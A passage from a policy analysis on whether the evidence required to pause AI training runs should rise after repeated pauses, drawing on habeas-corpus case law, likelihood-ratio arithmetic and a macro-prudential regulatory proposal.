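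The bar can also block people who made a correct argument before the courts accepted it. FindLaw's *Bowe v. United States* describes the case of Michael Bowe, who received ten extra years for using a gun in a "crime of violence". In 2016 he argued that part of the legal definition of such crimes was too vague, and lost. The Supreme Court agreed with his argument in another case in 2019, but an appeals panel turned him away because attempted robbery still counted under a different part of the definition. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that attempted robbery did not count under that part. When Bowe tried again, the panel refused to consider the vagueness argument because he had already made it.

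The Supreme Court held that the ban on repeating old claims doesn't apply to federal prisoners like Bowe, and sent his case back. The ban still applies to state prisoners. A pause agency could have the same problem if it acted on an early, weak test and then could not raise the same danger again once it had a good one.

Reynolds, in *“Second or Successive” Habeas Petitions and Late-Ripening Claims after Panetti v Quarterman*, points out that some valid claims arise only after the first petition. For example, a prisoner may become too mentally ill to be executed, years after the trial. Stevenson, in *The Politics of Fear and Death*, argues that politics as well as legal doctrine shaped the limits on later petitions, which Congress passed after the Oklahoma City bombing.

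This approach also requires deciding which pauses count as repeats, which can be difficult. In *Rivers v. Guerrero*, the Supreme Court treated a new petition as a repeat even though the first was still on appeal. Oyez explains that the Court did so because unlimited new filings would make it hard to reach a final judgment. If an AI treaty used the same rule, evidence that emerged while a developer was contesting its first pause would have to meet the higher standard.

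Strict limits on repeated requests make more sense for prisoners' petitions than for pauses in AI training. A petition concerns a trial that is over, so new facts are rare, whereas a model in training changes every day.

### Why the bar should perhaps fall

The main objection to an escalating standard is that the share of dangerous training runs may rise. If it does, weaker evidence would be enough to justify a pause.

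A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is how many times more likely the evidence is if the run is dangerous than if it is safe. A flag from the test in the first section's example has a ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%). Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose a pause is justified once the probability of danger reaches 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If 2% of runs are dangerous, the odds before the test are 2 to 98, and the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 to justify a pause. If 5% are dangerous, the required ratio is only about 2.1. Suppose the agency set its standard at 5.4 and doubled it after each pause. A third pause would then need a ratio of about 21.8.

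| Share of runs that are dangerous | Ratio that justifies a pause | Probability of danger required for the third pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.4 | 31% |
| 5% | 2.1 | 53% |
| 10% | 1 | 71% |

If the share of runs that are dangerous rose to 5%, the agency would have to let a run continue until danger was more likely than not, even though a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify a pause. If the share reached 10%, a pause would be justified with no evidence against the particular run. Nobody knows how fast the share will rise, and better safety methods could lower it. But a rule that can only become stricter about evidence is based on the assumption that the share won't rise.

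Defenders of escalation can answer that each false alarm makes the regime more fragile, so the probability that justifies a pause should rise too. The formula for the risk that a major power leaves supports this up to a point. With the values used there, doubling the departure risk per false alarm from 10% to 20% raises the threshold from 10% to 17.5%. If 2% of runs are still dangerous, the required ratio almost doubles, from 5.4 to 10.4. But if the share of dangerous runs has meanwhile risen to 5%, the required ratio falls from 5.4 to 4.0. The agency should then act on weaker evidence than before, even though each false alarm is twice as likely to drive a major power out.

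### Mehta's early warning design

AI governance proposals rarely address what should happen after repeated alarms, and none of the draft treaties described earlier sets a different standard for a second or third pause. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) offers a more detailed scheme for AI systems that developers use internally. The scheme is modelled on the rules that make banks hold more capital during credit booms. A government clearinghouse would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures and pass them to specialist groups.

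Three scores would determine how strictly a developer must control each model. They measure the damage the model could do if it misbehaved, how thoroughly independent experts have tested it, and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. The damage score is the training compute multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for the model's autonomy and reach.

Mehta gives the example of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with an autonomy factor of 0.70 and a reach factor of 0.15. Its score is about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed little about the tools the model can use, so the regulator takes the top of the uncertainty range, 6.4 × 10²⁵. This puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Uncertainty therefore leads to tighter controls here, but it would block a pause under an escalating evidence standard.

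The controls also tighten when AI capabilities across the industry are advancing quickly and relax when progress slows. If a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold declared in advance, the regulator can tighten them at once. If the same method of bypassing safeguards works at two laboratories, the clearinghouse treats the repetition as a sign of wider danger, so repeated alarms make action easier.

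Mehta includes no rule for false alarms or for controls that safe models repeatedly trigger, but the design provides for courts to review escalation decisions and for legislators to renew the system periodically. Mehta also argues that rules which visibly relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive changes of government. Relaxing rules in this way might reduce the backlash that an escalating standard is meant to prevent, without making the next pause harder to justify.

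### Choosing what raises the bar

Drafters who still want an escalating standard could limit the damage by counting only pauses that evaluators found to be false alarms. Suppose an agency has ordered ten pauses. Evaluators confirmed a danger in two and found three to be false alarms, while five remain unconfirmed. The required likelihood ratio would now be 256 times the original if it doubled after every pause without a confirmed danger, but eight times if it doubled only after false alarms.

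This gives the agency a reason to leave embarrassing cases open. An independent panel should therefore classify each pause, and it could count an unconfirmed pause as a false alarm if the agency failed to run the tests it promised. A pause that removed a real danger should not count against the agency.

The standard could also reset for a new model or a new hazard. A false alarm about one model's knowledge of biology is little evidence of whether its successor can break into computers. But the higher standard might rarely apply, because developers release models so often and an agency could call every alarm new, as governments did with threats at their borders. A gradual return to the original standard would leave less to argue about. Ackerman's timetable takes six months to get from 80% to a simple majority, and AI changes so quickly that a treaty would need a faster one.

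A better reform may be to require independent evidence rather than more evidence. If 2% of runs are dangerous, two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, raise the probability that a run is dangerous to 62%. If the second test repeats the errors of the first, its flag adds nothing, and the probability stays at 16%. Ten such flags would also leave it at 16%, but an agency that collected them could appear to have met a very high standard.

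OpenAI's second test of Astra, which used newer software flaws than the first, is a good example of independent evidence. An agency could also use different evaluators or look for incidents outside the laboratory. Requiring independent evidence stops one faulty test from causing repeated pauses, without making it harder to justify a pause over a real danger that several methods can detect.

### One developer and three alarms

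Suppose an agency's test flags the same model in March and again in June, both times falsely and because of the same fault in the test. In October the repaired test flags the developer's new, more capable model, which is dangerous. Each flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 at face value. The share of dangerous runs has risen from 2% to 5% by October, so the third flag implies a 32% probability of danger.

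Under a constant standard of 5.4, the agency pauses the developer all three times. An escalating standard doubles to 10.9 after the March pause, which avoids the needless pause in June but prevents the justified one in October. A resetting standard doubles for the March model only, so the agency skips the June pause but still pauses the developer in October. A constant standard that requires independent evidence has the same result, because the June flag came from the test that had already failed.

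If each false pause carries a 10% risk that a major power leaves and the regime collapses, the standards compare as follows:

| Standard | June (false alarm) | October (real danger) | Chance that the regime survives and stops the dangerous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Pause | Pause | 81% |
| Escalating | No pause | No pause | 0% |
| Resetting for a new model | No pause | Pause | 90% |
| Constant, with independent evidence | No pause | Pause | 90% |

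In October, the escalating standard narrowly prevents a pause, because it requires a probability of about 36% and the flag indicates only 32%. But if a catastrophe does a hundred times as much harm as a pause, ignoring a 32% risk does as much expected harm as 32 pauses, far more than the one pause the rule avoided in June.

The resetting standard does well here because the real danger came with a new model. If the danger had appeared in the old model, the higher standard would still have applied and the agency could not have acted, while the constant standard would have had an 81% chance of stopping it. Resetting is therefore better only if more than 90% of such dangers come with a new model or hazard, or more than 99% if the departure risk is 1% per false pause.

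The independent-evidence rule would have worked for either model, but only because the agency had repaired its test by October. If the faulty test had still been in use, the agency would have had to ignore a true alarm. A treaty with this rule should therefore require the agency, before the developer's next review, to repair or replace any test that causes a false pause.
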